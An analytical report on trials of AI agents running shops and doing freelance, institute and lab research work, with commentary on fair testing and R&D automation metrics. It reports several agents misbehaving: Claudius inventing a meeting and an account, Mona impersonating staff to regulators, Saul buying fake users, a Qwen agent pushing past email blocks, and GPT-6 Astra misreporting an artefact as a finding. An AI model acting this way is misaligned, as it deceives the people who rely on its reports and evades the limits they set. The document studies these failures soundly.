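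Remembering earlier decisions was a more ordinary problem. One worker at Andon Market came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Stan reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and lost track of it. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Accounts differ on how lenient Luna had been. Stan mentions months of warnings and extra training, while etailment reports 27 late arrivals without a warning.

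Luna still had the policy in its records but failed to look it up when it became relevant, so more storage wouldn't have helped. Claudius had a similar problem in the lunchroom shop. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Mona placed ten orders with the same supplier in 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery. Checklists and reminders can prevent many such lapses, as they do in human firms, but someone has to foresee what the agent will forget.

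False reports would be harder for an owner to deal with. Some were simple errors. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into an account that it had made up, and it once promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. To explain that episode, it recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. An agent that relies on its notes for memory may then act on events it made up. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna told a reporter that the shop sold tea, which it didn't, and claimed to have signed the lease.

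Other false statements had a purpose. Mona impersonated Andon Labs employees in emails to the alcohol licensing department, and Saul tried to buy the users it was supposed to attract. An owner who reads only a monthly summary might take Saul's new users for real growth. A firm that keeps only a few people to set objectives and check the figures therefore needs more reliable reports than one where people see the work every day.

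Project Vend provides the best evidence on resisting manipulation, because Anthropic's employees spent months trying to manipulate its agents. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee claimed without evidence that his whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius believed him and, after a further suggestion, announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive. The organisers had to take the post back and give it to Seymour Cash. Anthropic suspects that many such problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful and so treated customers as friends.

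In the second phase, Claudius became much better at finding goods, setting profitable prices and completing sales with honest customers. It improved least at resisting manipulation, and determined customers could still fool it. Most shops don't have customers who spend time inventing tricks, but a business known to be run by AI would attract them, and they would try to get things worth more than snacks.

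The agents also had trouble judging when to stop. Luna kept buying candles, and Claudius and Seymour Cash sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". The Qwen agent treated the blocks on its email as a technical obstacle, although they were good evidence that it should stop writing to strangers. Other agents in the same trial gave up too early. Almost all of them spent most of their time inactive, and the one running on Meta's Muse paused for more than 40 of the 72 hours. A competent employee with no orders would have used that time to try something else.

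Better models seem to manage money better. Petersson told NBC News, as PYMNTS reports, that the earlier vending agents kept buying because they didn't understand how close they were to bankruptcy, and that Luna understands its balance better. This is his impression from watching both, and they ran different businesses with different tools. It fits the results at Andon Market, which lost money steadily but didn't spend everything on novelties within weeks.

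The agents also sometimes overlooked the law, a less obvious gap because the models had probably read the relevant rules. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a US law of 1958 bans such deals. Claudius also offered a colleague a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. At Andon Market, the company had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law unless the workers paid attention to it. This gap would probably be one of the easier ones to close, because looking up the rules before signing a contract or setting a shift is a procedure, like the price check that helped Claudius.

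### What a fair test would need

None of these trials compared the agents with people using the same AI. A person with a chatbot, $300 and three days might also earn nothing, and many new shops lose money in their first months, so zero revenue or an early loss doesn't show that the agents did worse than people would have. To estimate whether removing people raises or lowers output, organisers would have to give a human-AI team the same money, premises and time as the agents, and make both pay all their costs.

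At Andon Market, the AI cost about $4,000 a month. For the same amount, a competing shop could hire a manager for 100 hours a month at $30 an hour and spend the remaining $1,000 on AI. If the two shops had similar locations and the same rent, the difference in profit would fairly measure what the manager adds. With only two shops, though, a bus stop or a rainy month might decide the result, so the organisers would need many pairs and should randomly choose which shop in each pair gets the manager.

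Seven failed attempts are too few to rule out a success rate of up to about one in three. If AI agents had a 35% chance of making a sale under Bottleneck Labs' conditions, seven attempts in a row would still fail about 5% of the time. Even this limit assumes that the models were equally able and the runs independent. The shop and the café had only one attempt each.

The organisers would also have to record every time a person helps the AI. Andon Labs did part of a manager's job when it told Luna to look up its attendance policy, as did the Anthropic employee who stopped the onion contract, but the accounts did not include this work. Leaving it out makes the AI look more capable than it is, so a fair test would count the hours of help as wages. It would also use ordinary customers, because an office full of people trying to trick the AI makes it look less capable.

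A test of an AI's ability to run a business should give it working accounts and let it past bot checks, because failing a check designed to exclude machines doesn't measure business sense. But an investor who wants to know whether an AI-only firm can make money this year should leave the checks in place, along with any legal limits on what an AI may sign.

The café's autumn sales suggest that the test has to last long enough for curiosity to fade. Revenue also can't be the only measure. If a few of the strangers billed by the Qwen agent had paid, Bottleneck Labs could have recorded the first successful business among the seven. Organisers should deduct refunds and the cost of harm to others from revenue, or disqualify firms that cheat.

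The companies behind these trials also have an interest in the results. Anthropic sells the models that ran Project Vend and the shop. Petersson has said his company's vision is "to automate everything, every part of the organization", although the founders also say they want to expose the risks before others take them. Funny failures attract publicity, and readers can't tell how many dull trials went unreported. The companies did publish results that embarrassed the AI, which counts in their favour, but an independent organiser should choose the businesses and keep the books.

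Newer models might also change the results. Luna was still running on Sonnet 4.6 in August 2026, when Opus 5 was already winning in the simulation. A fair test would give both sides the best model available and let both upgrade.

The hardest competitor for Luna to beat would probably be another Luna with a little human help. Someone could visit the shop for two hours every Friday to look at the unsold candles and question prices such as $48 for a $25 book. At $30 an hour, this would cost about $260 a month, compared with $4,000 for the AI. If the visits raised monthly profit by more than they cost, the shop would still do better with human help than with Luna alone.

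## Testing AI on an institute's own work and on freelance projects

Bottleneck Labs' agents never found customers who could judge their work. An established organisation already has people who want its work, and its managers would want to know whether an AI agent could produce that work to the usual standard. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, tested AI models on its own work. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI ran a similar test using projects that freelancers had completed for pay.

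### Eleven tasks at Epoch

Epoch's Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six leading models 11 realistic tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, and had its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

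For each task, a rubric listed the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A model's score is the share of those requirements that its output met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the highest-scoring models in October 2026 were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which both averaged 65%.

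The models did best where the task was clearly defined, as in coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to use judgment or pick up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style, but it crammed so much information into one chart that the chart conveyed little. An Epoch designer given the same task drew a clean, simple chart.

GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that could do more harm when it ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Suppose a model answers 78 of 100 questions, runs out of tokens on the other 22, and gets 60 right. Its accuracy is 60% if the missing answers count as errors and 77% if they are excluded. A colleague who read only Astra's conclusion would have no reason to suspect that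 the low budget had caused the failures.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on those two newer models and four others. None met the employee standard, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) announced that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index. Fable 5.1 had scored 166 in October. Some of that rise could be due to a new way of calculating the index, dated 4 November on Epoch AI's *Publications* page. A model could still have improved a great deal at Epoch's tasks without meeting the standard, because even meeting 90% of the requirements would not be enough.

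### How a score of 65% can leave nothing usable

If the pump-manual firm checked 100 manuals against 20 requirements each, an AI system could score 65% by meeting all 20 in 65 manuals and none in the other 35, or by meeting 13 in every manual. The firm would have 65 manuals to sell in the first case and none in the second. Epoch's results resemble the second case, since Hong and colleagues report that the work on every task would have been rejected or revised if an employee had submitted it.

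The missing 35% may also be the hardest part. The models could suggest promising directions for research, for example, but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could carry out. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against reading a score of 65% as 65% of the way to automation.

An AI draft that Epoch could not publish as it stands can still save time. Suppose an employee needs ten hours to write a report, but only three to check an AI draft and four to repair it. The draft then saves Epoch three hours. In the notation used for Cotra's thresholds, the AI has raised Y while Y(A) is still zero for that report. If checking and repairing the draft would take eleven hours, the employee should write the report from scratch.

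Once most drafts are good enough to publish, the employee's seven hours of checking and repairs could shrink to a few minutes. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over one task after another as AI reaches that point. Epoch has already partly handed over basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first attempt. The researchers then removed chart-making from the evaluation. That is sensible if they want to find out what AI still can't do, but the average then leaves out some of AI's progress. An estimate of how much of Epoch's work AI can do has to include the removed tasks as well.

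AI companies often publish partial scores too. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the day Epoch published its follow-up. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the company's claim that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. These scores include credit for partly completed work, so they have the same weakness as a rubric average.

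Some benchmarks use stricter scoring. On a legal benchmark in the same announcement, a submission scores zero on the main measure if it contains a material factual error, such as an invented citation. OpenAI says that Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2, though its pass rate could still be low. On a test of spreadsheet analysis, Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. A model with a 91% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt would do about as well. That model would get about 91% of the questions right if asked each one once, but an employer who needed the same analysis every month would soon notice its errors.

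### One researcher tries to hand over his job

Epoch AI's tests grew out of an experiment by Anson Ho, one of its senior researchers, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026). Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each of three tasks, which he chose because he expected them to be difficult for AI. He counted a task as done only if he would use the result himself.

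| Task | Result in February 2026 | Ho's chance of success by the end of 2026 | Date by which he gave it a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for an economic model | A working site with wrong results and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article about data he supplied | Readable, but with too many errors to be worth repairing | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article to Substack and Epoch's website | Main text copied to Substack, footnotes made up | 10% | Mid-2028 |

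The economic model has more than forty parameters and is hard to solve reliably. Claude Code quickly built a website that looked convincing, but many of the site's predictions were far from the original model's. A visitor who didn't know the original model could easily have trusted the site's predictions.

Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 the article's topic, the data and earlier posts as examples of style. Claude's draft left out some of the survey questions it was supposed to cover and explained one result with claims Ho could find no support for. He thought it unfair to judge a first draft, since his colleagues comment on his own drafts, so he gave Claude about forty comments over two rounds. Claude added the missing graphs and links, but new problems appeared, and Ho decided he would rather rewrite the piece from scratch.

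This is relevant to whether Epoch's later evaluation, which gave the models no feedback, was fair. A new employee with one attempt and nobody to ask might also score below 100%. But Ho's experience suggests that feedback wouldn't have made every draft good enough, and a person who writes forty comments on a draft is doing much of the work.

Moving the finished article takes Ho about two hours, most of it tedious. Claude, working through a browser extension, couldn't copy the whole text and read the document one screenshot at a time instead. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, copied the main text but invented the footnotes and put them in the wrong format. Its cursor also hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. The article wasn't sent, but Ho was watching and ready to step in, a safeguard that an AI-only organisation couldn't rely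 on.

AI systems have probably become better at this kind of work since February. Mantell and Stewart describe a benchmark in which models play the strategy game Slay the Spire by clicking on the screen. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. This doesn't show that they could now manage Substack's footnotes, because a game has fixed rules and the models already had a lot of information about this one.

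Ho's estimates imply at most a 50% chance that AI can do all three tasks by early 2029, because he gives the article alone only an even chance by then. Even at that point, he doesn't expect to lose his job. For instance, if Claude became better at preparing questions for Epoch's podcast, the staff would still have to understand the questions and ask good follow-ups during the conversation. He expects to spend more time managing AI systems, dealing with their odd weaknesses and developing ideas, and to keep doing this for a handful of years after AI can do large parts of his present work.

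The later tests are only a weak check on Ho's forecasts. They included interactive tools and short research reports, which resemble two of his tasks, and no model had met Epoch's standard by November. But Ho had given AI only a 5% or 10% chance of success by the end of the year, so almost any forecaster would have predicted failure. Results from 2028 will be much more informative.

### Freelance projects and what a client would accept

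Eleven tasks are a small sample, and an institute's own tasks may suit the way it works. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects, obtained mostly from experienced workers on the freelance platform Upwork. They include 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, audio, data analysis and web applications. The professionals reported a median time of 11.5 hours and a median cost of $200 per project, but some large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

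Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but these often failed. A design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. Trained workers and subject experts therefore compared the AI's files with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well as the professional.

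They report that the graders agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. But nearly all the work was bad, and two graders who each accepted 2.5% of the deliverables at random would agree about 95% of the time. We can therefore learn little from this figure about how well the graders agreed on work that was almost good enough. Their agreement on such work will matter more as the models improve.

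When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026, Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and Fable 5 about 16%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, based on the 218 projects that the organisers could evaluate before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, equivalent to 38 of the full 240 projects.

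The newer models also had a better set-up. They ran in their developers' own coding tools, with a desktop of more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. The organisers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because its tokens cost more. Some of the increase since 2025 therefore comes from the set-up, though an organisation using these agents could adopt it too.

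At this success rate, an AI-only freelance business that took every job would probably struggle. If each attempt used the full $150 limit, the business would spend about $950 for each deliverable a client accepted, more than the average project's price of $633. Actual spending may have been well below the limit, and the business could do better by taking only the kinds of work at which its agents succeed.

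Mazeika and colleagues have a measure that shows how valuable this choice is. "Autoflation" is the percentage by which the cost of all the projects falls when each one goes to the cheapest worker able to complete it:

Autoflation = 1 − (sum of the lower of H and A for each project) / (sum of H)

H is the professional's price and A is the cost of the cheapest AI that completes the project. If no AI completes it, A is infinite and the professional gets the job. Suppose there are ten projects at $600 each, and an AI can complete two of them for $100 each. The total cost falls from $6,000 to $5,000, so autoflation is about 17%.

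A well-run human-AI organisation would assign work in much the same way, but the formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts. If the manager has to try the AI on all ten projects to find the two it can do, at $100 per attempt, the total is $5,800 and the saving shrinks to about 3%. Most of the saving therefore depends on knowing beforehand which projects to give to the AI.

The length of a job helps little in making that choice. In the index, the models did at least as well on projects that had taken people longer, and perhaps slightly better. An AI can fail to transcribe music that a skilled professional could transcribe quickly, while current models can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. The organisers therefore decided against summarising their results as a time horizon.

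Epoch's results look worse than this, since newer models produced no acceptable deliverables, but the difference could be chance. An agent that succeeds on 15.8% of jobs would fail eleven in a row about 15% of the time. Epoch had also removed the one task that AI could usually do.

### Work that looks finished

Many of the failures in these tests would be easy to miss. Astra's experiment had a finding, and Ho's website had working graphs. Asked to design a bathroom in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. Fable 5's engagement ring was much better than earlier attempts, but up close, it had prongs that no professional would have delivered.

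An AI-only organisation would need another AI to catch such faults. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. The center tuned the judge so that its overall acceptance rate on four earlier models matched the human graders' rate. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.3%. It accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's work, while people accepted 8.3%.

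The judge approved about 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables and people approved 15, so at least 28 of the 43 were unacceptable. A firm that relied on this judge would send clients unacceptable work about two times out of three. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a firm choose a model, but not decide whether a particular deliverable, such as a floor plan, was ready.

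The organisers explain that judging a deliverable properly means operating the same professional software as the worker, which current agents do badly. A reviewer who never opens the 3D file, for example, can't discover that the picture is fake. Claudius's chief executive in the lunchroom shop had a similar weakness. Automated criticism did improve the results when an agent reviewed drafts during the work. But a critic can help by finding only some of the faults, whereas a final check has to find nearly all of them.

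### What self-contained projects leave out

Freelance projects suit testing because someone can hand over everything needed to complete them. In the Remote Labor Index, the brief and files came from the professional who had already done the job, which ensured that they contained enough information to finish it. If the client had at first left out the size of the bathroom, for example, the professional had obtained it before the AI saw the project.

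Mazeika and colleagues also excluded work that required interacting with people, being physically present, or waiting to see whether it had succeeded. They excluded search engine optimisation for the last reason, since a website takes time to rise in the rankings. These exclusions make the grading more reliable, but they remove much of what was difficult for Luna and Saul, who had to deal with staff, strangers and the delayed effects of their own decisions.

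Florian Brand and Greg Burnham reached a similar conclusion about tests of this kind in their February 2026 review for Epoch AI, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* They expect AIs that do better on these benchmarks to be more economically useful, but think the tasks are too self-contained for the results to indicate full automation. In the pump-manual firm, an AI could complete every chapter, drawing and translation as a separate project, but someone would still have to notice in week six that a changed seal affects all of them.

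Ho makes a related criticism of GDPval, OpenAI's expensive collection of tasks from many occupations. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after its release, while the economic effects of AI remained modest. He thinks researchers choose clean tasks with clear end points because they need to run evaluations quickly and often. Slow adoption might also explain part of the gap, because firms take time to reorganise even around a tool that works. But the failures at Epoch, where the staff were eager to try AI and knew how to use it, suggest that the models' limited abilities are also part of the reason.

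Researchers also disagree about which tasks to include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in areas where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. This is a good way to follow the most advanced models but a poor way to find out whether AI could run a whole organisation, because a chip design company also has to lease offices and apply for permits.

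Epoch's own tasks are closer to organisational work, because the models had to find their way around a workspace and learn a house style. People still chose what to investigate, which is a large part of a research institute's job. Ho also gave Claude the idea for its article, and he expects AI to take longer to match him on posts that need an original idea.

Outsiders can't easily check how well the freelance projects represent remote work, because the organisers keep 230 of the 240 private so that developers can't train on them. Epoch AI marks the *Remote Labor Index* entry in its catalogue of benchmarks "Not enough info".

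### The professional who also has the AI

All these tests compare AI working alone with a professional standard, and none includes a professional who uses the same AI. The freelancers finished their projects before Fable 5 existed. If one of them repeated the bathroom project today, Fable 5 might draw the floor plan while the freelancer corrected the 3D model, and the client could get a better design or a lower price. An automation rate of 100% would show that AI could match the freelancers' old work, but not that it could beat what they can do now with AI.

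Epoch's standard already reflects AI to some extent, because its employees use AI in their daily work. The standard could also rise. If Fable 5.2 saves a designer half a day on each graphic, Epoch might start to expect interactive graphics, and a model that would have passed in 2026 could fail in 2027.

If AI alone can produce work that a client would accept, whether the client still hires a person depends on whether better work is worth paying for. A basic chart only has to be correct and readable. Once AI can make one for a few cents, a designer who makes it slightly prettier isn't worth the extra cost, so producing an acceptable chart is almost enough for AI to replace the designer. An advertisement, however, has to compete with other advertisements, so the client may prefer to pay another $200 for an animator who uses the same AI to make one that sells more.

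## AI laboratories: how much of their research AI now does

Staff at the companies that build AI models use them before anyone else, and their work suits the models better than designing a bathroom or running a café does. Many researchers therefore expect AI research to be one of the first fields in which AI could work without people.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop about this question that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. It divides the technical work at an AI company between research scientists and research engineers. The scientists think of hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. The engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs and collect data.

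Nearly all AI research happens on a computer, and much of the engineering is easy to test because a program either runs or crashes. Models have improved quickly at this kind of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and tests whether it can reproduce the results. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later.

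The developers also have two advantages over other users, according to Toner and colleagues. They know what their models are good at, so they choose suitable tasks, and they tend to adapt new models to their own work, which they know best. One employee at the workshop had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training later models, far more than he could have built himself.

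Some of the work is harder to test. A laboratory can't keep repeating its largest training run to find out whether one decision helped, whereas a chess program can play another game with very little computation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, add that progress in safety is harder to measure than progress in capability, partly because a model may hide its misbehaviour. An AI company could also pass all of Cotra's thresholds in research and still need people to raise money, hire staff, and rent computers and offices.

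### What OpenAI and Anthropic count

OpenAI reports both how much its researchers use agents and how often the agents succeed. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday in mid-August. Before June, the agents' total running time had been shorter than the staff's working time. By October, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), use had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. The October figure includes weekends, so it isn't directly comparable with the 3.1.

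Running time measures effort rather than results, so an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that spends the same time finding a serious bug. Success rates are more informative. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reports that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

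The rates vary much more by kind of work. The figures for technical questions and training environments come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the others come from OpenAI's update.

| Kind of work at OpenAI | Share agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
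| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

The 29% figure for environments is compatible with the story of the employee who generated a thousand of them. He could keep the ones that worked and repair or discard the others, whereas OpenAI's figure includes only what the agents finished on their own.

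In September OpenAI also announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A task can meet this definition even if a researcher has to correct the agent several times before it succeeds. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks at which agents succeeded.

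OpenAI warns that the success rates partly reflect which tasks people delegate. If researchers learned to stop giving agents hopeless tasks, the rate would rise without any improvement in the model. If they began delegating harder tasks instead, the real improvement would be larger than the rates suggest. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded. Such a classifier needs checking, because the automated judge for the Remote Labor Index accepted more than twice as much work as people did. Success was easier to judge in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear from the records, but agents may well do worse on those tasks.

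Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how independently Claude works, using a six-level scale from Epoch AI that Raj summarises in *AI is now building AI*. At AL0, AI isn't involved. At AL3, it "collaborates", doing large pieces of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, no person is involved. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so collaboration under close direction was still the most common arrangement.

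None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5. At that level, Claude would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*).

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to do the rating. A Claude model rating another Claude's work may miss the same faults the other missed, as the AI chief executive did in the lunchroom shop. The more serious problem is that AL4 covers very different kinds of supervision. One supervisor may read a finished analysis and change nothing, while another may notice that the whole experiment used the wrong data. Only the second result would have been useless without the supervisor. The 26% therefore doesn't measure how much of Anthropic's research would continue if the people left.

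### How much faster the research has become

METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI systems, evaluated Anthropic from August to October 2026, working inside the company with access to internal data and interviews with staff. Its main conclusion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers this estimate very uncertain and thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

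The estimate depends largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). As late as September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Haiku 5.5's documentation put it at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

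There are good reasons to doubt that research as a whole has doubled in speed. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may improve fastest on those. Growth may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would exaggerate the change. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a report by the little-known news site Bot Mutiny, says that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. The change looks smaller at OpenAI, where researchers also use agents heavily. iXBT reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's version of the index since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, though the two figures come from different versions of the index and overlapping periods.

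Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too. That concern is reasonable, but the cuts leave readers dependent on METR's judgment about the most important question, what caused the speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause it, and guesses that about 80% of it comes from the use of AI.

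Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates for themselves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls and interviews, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a gain in one person's productivity isn't the same as a gain in the company's. In its May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR had criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and noted that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

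Even so, a twelvefold gain for each person and a doubling for the company could both be true. If a share p of the time needed for a result becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, which engineers first used for computers, the steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster research can get. Suppose a research result takes 100 days, of which people spend 50 writing code and analysing data and 50 waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding and analysis 12 times faster, those 50 days shrink to about four. The result then takes about 54 days, and research is 1.85 times as fast. Even if the coding and analysis took no time at all, research would be only twice as fast, because the experiments would still take 50 days.

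The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now generates so much code at Anthropic that human review has become the constraint. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive AI sessions used to set up, direct and supervise AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

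An agent that spends eight of every ten hours waiting for people could finish five times sooner if it never asked anyone. In the equation for deference, Y = Y(A) + v − c, the waiting is part of c, the cost of involving people. Anthropic has published no comparable figure for v, the value of its employees' answers. c may also be lower than 80% suggests, because an idle agent uses almost no computing and the employee who keeps it waiting may be answering five other agents.

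### If the AI left, and if the people did

METR's estimates allow a rough calculation of how much Anthropic's progress would slow without AI. If the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI adds 0.72, and people without it would progress at about 1.18. Removing AI would then slow Anthropic by 38%. The slowdown would be 18% with METR's low figure of 1.3 for the present pace, and 53% with its high figure of 3.

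These percentages are probably too low. Anthropic's researchers already used some AI in 2024 and 2025, so a pace of 1 includes some help from AI. Engineers who have let Claude write most of their code would also need time to get back into practice at writing it themselves.

The central estimate is that people without agents could maintain 62% of Anthropic's present pace, so parity would require agents without people to maintain more than that. Nobody has published an estimate of the pace agents could maintain, but most of the evidence suggests it would be much lower. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

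OpenAI asked its researchers who had come up with the central ideas behind its recent models. As Infobae reports, those who work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with important insights. Another said the idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models. People may remember their own part in a conversation better than Codex's, but that bias would apply to both models, so the change in the pretraining researchers' answers is still notable.

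In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a study from outside the laboratories, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Two cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they fit the results at Epoch AI. Agents there could suggest research directions but struggled to design feasible experiments. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes similar weaknesses at OpenAI, including poor research judgment and work that looks finished but needs substantial correction.

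Agents left alone in a laboratory could keep experiments running, restart those that crashed and try many small variations on methods people had already developed. Some of these variations would probably improve a model. AI research may therefore have passed adequacy, a milestone Cotra expected to pass unnoticed. But reaching half the pace of a leading laboratory would take more than small improvements, and parity still looks some way off.

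OpenAI came close to asking about the removal test directly when it surveyed 101 members of its research organisation on what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If the agents had reached parity, respondents would be willing to give up the whole team to keep them.

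The 40% figure doesn't mean that agents do 40% of the work. Someone who imagines a smaller team may assume that the strongest researchers stay, so losing the first 40% would do less harm than losing the last 40%. Over three months, a team could also use ideas that its departing members had already contributed. If the question had been about three years, people might have been willing to give up fewer colleagues.

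In another OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. This is good evidence that agents can replace some engineering help, but no evidence that they can replace the person who decides what to try, since the researcher stays in both cases. The spending fits this preference. In October, the median researcher's use of agents cost $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, though OpenAI presumably pays much less than that to run its own models.

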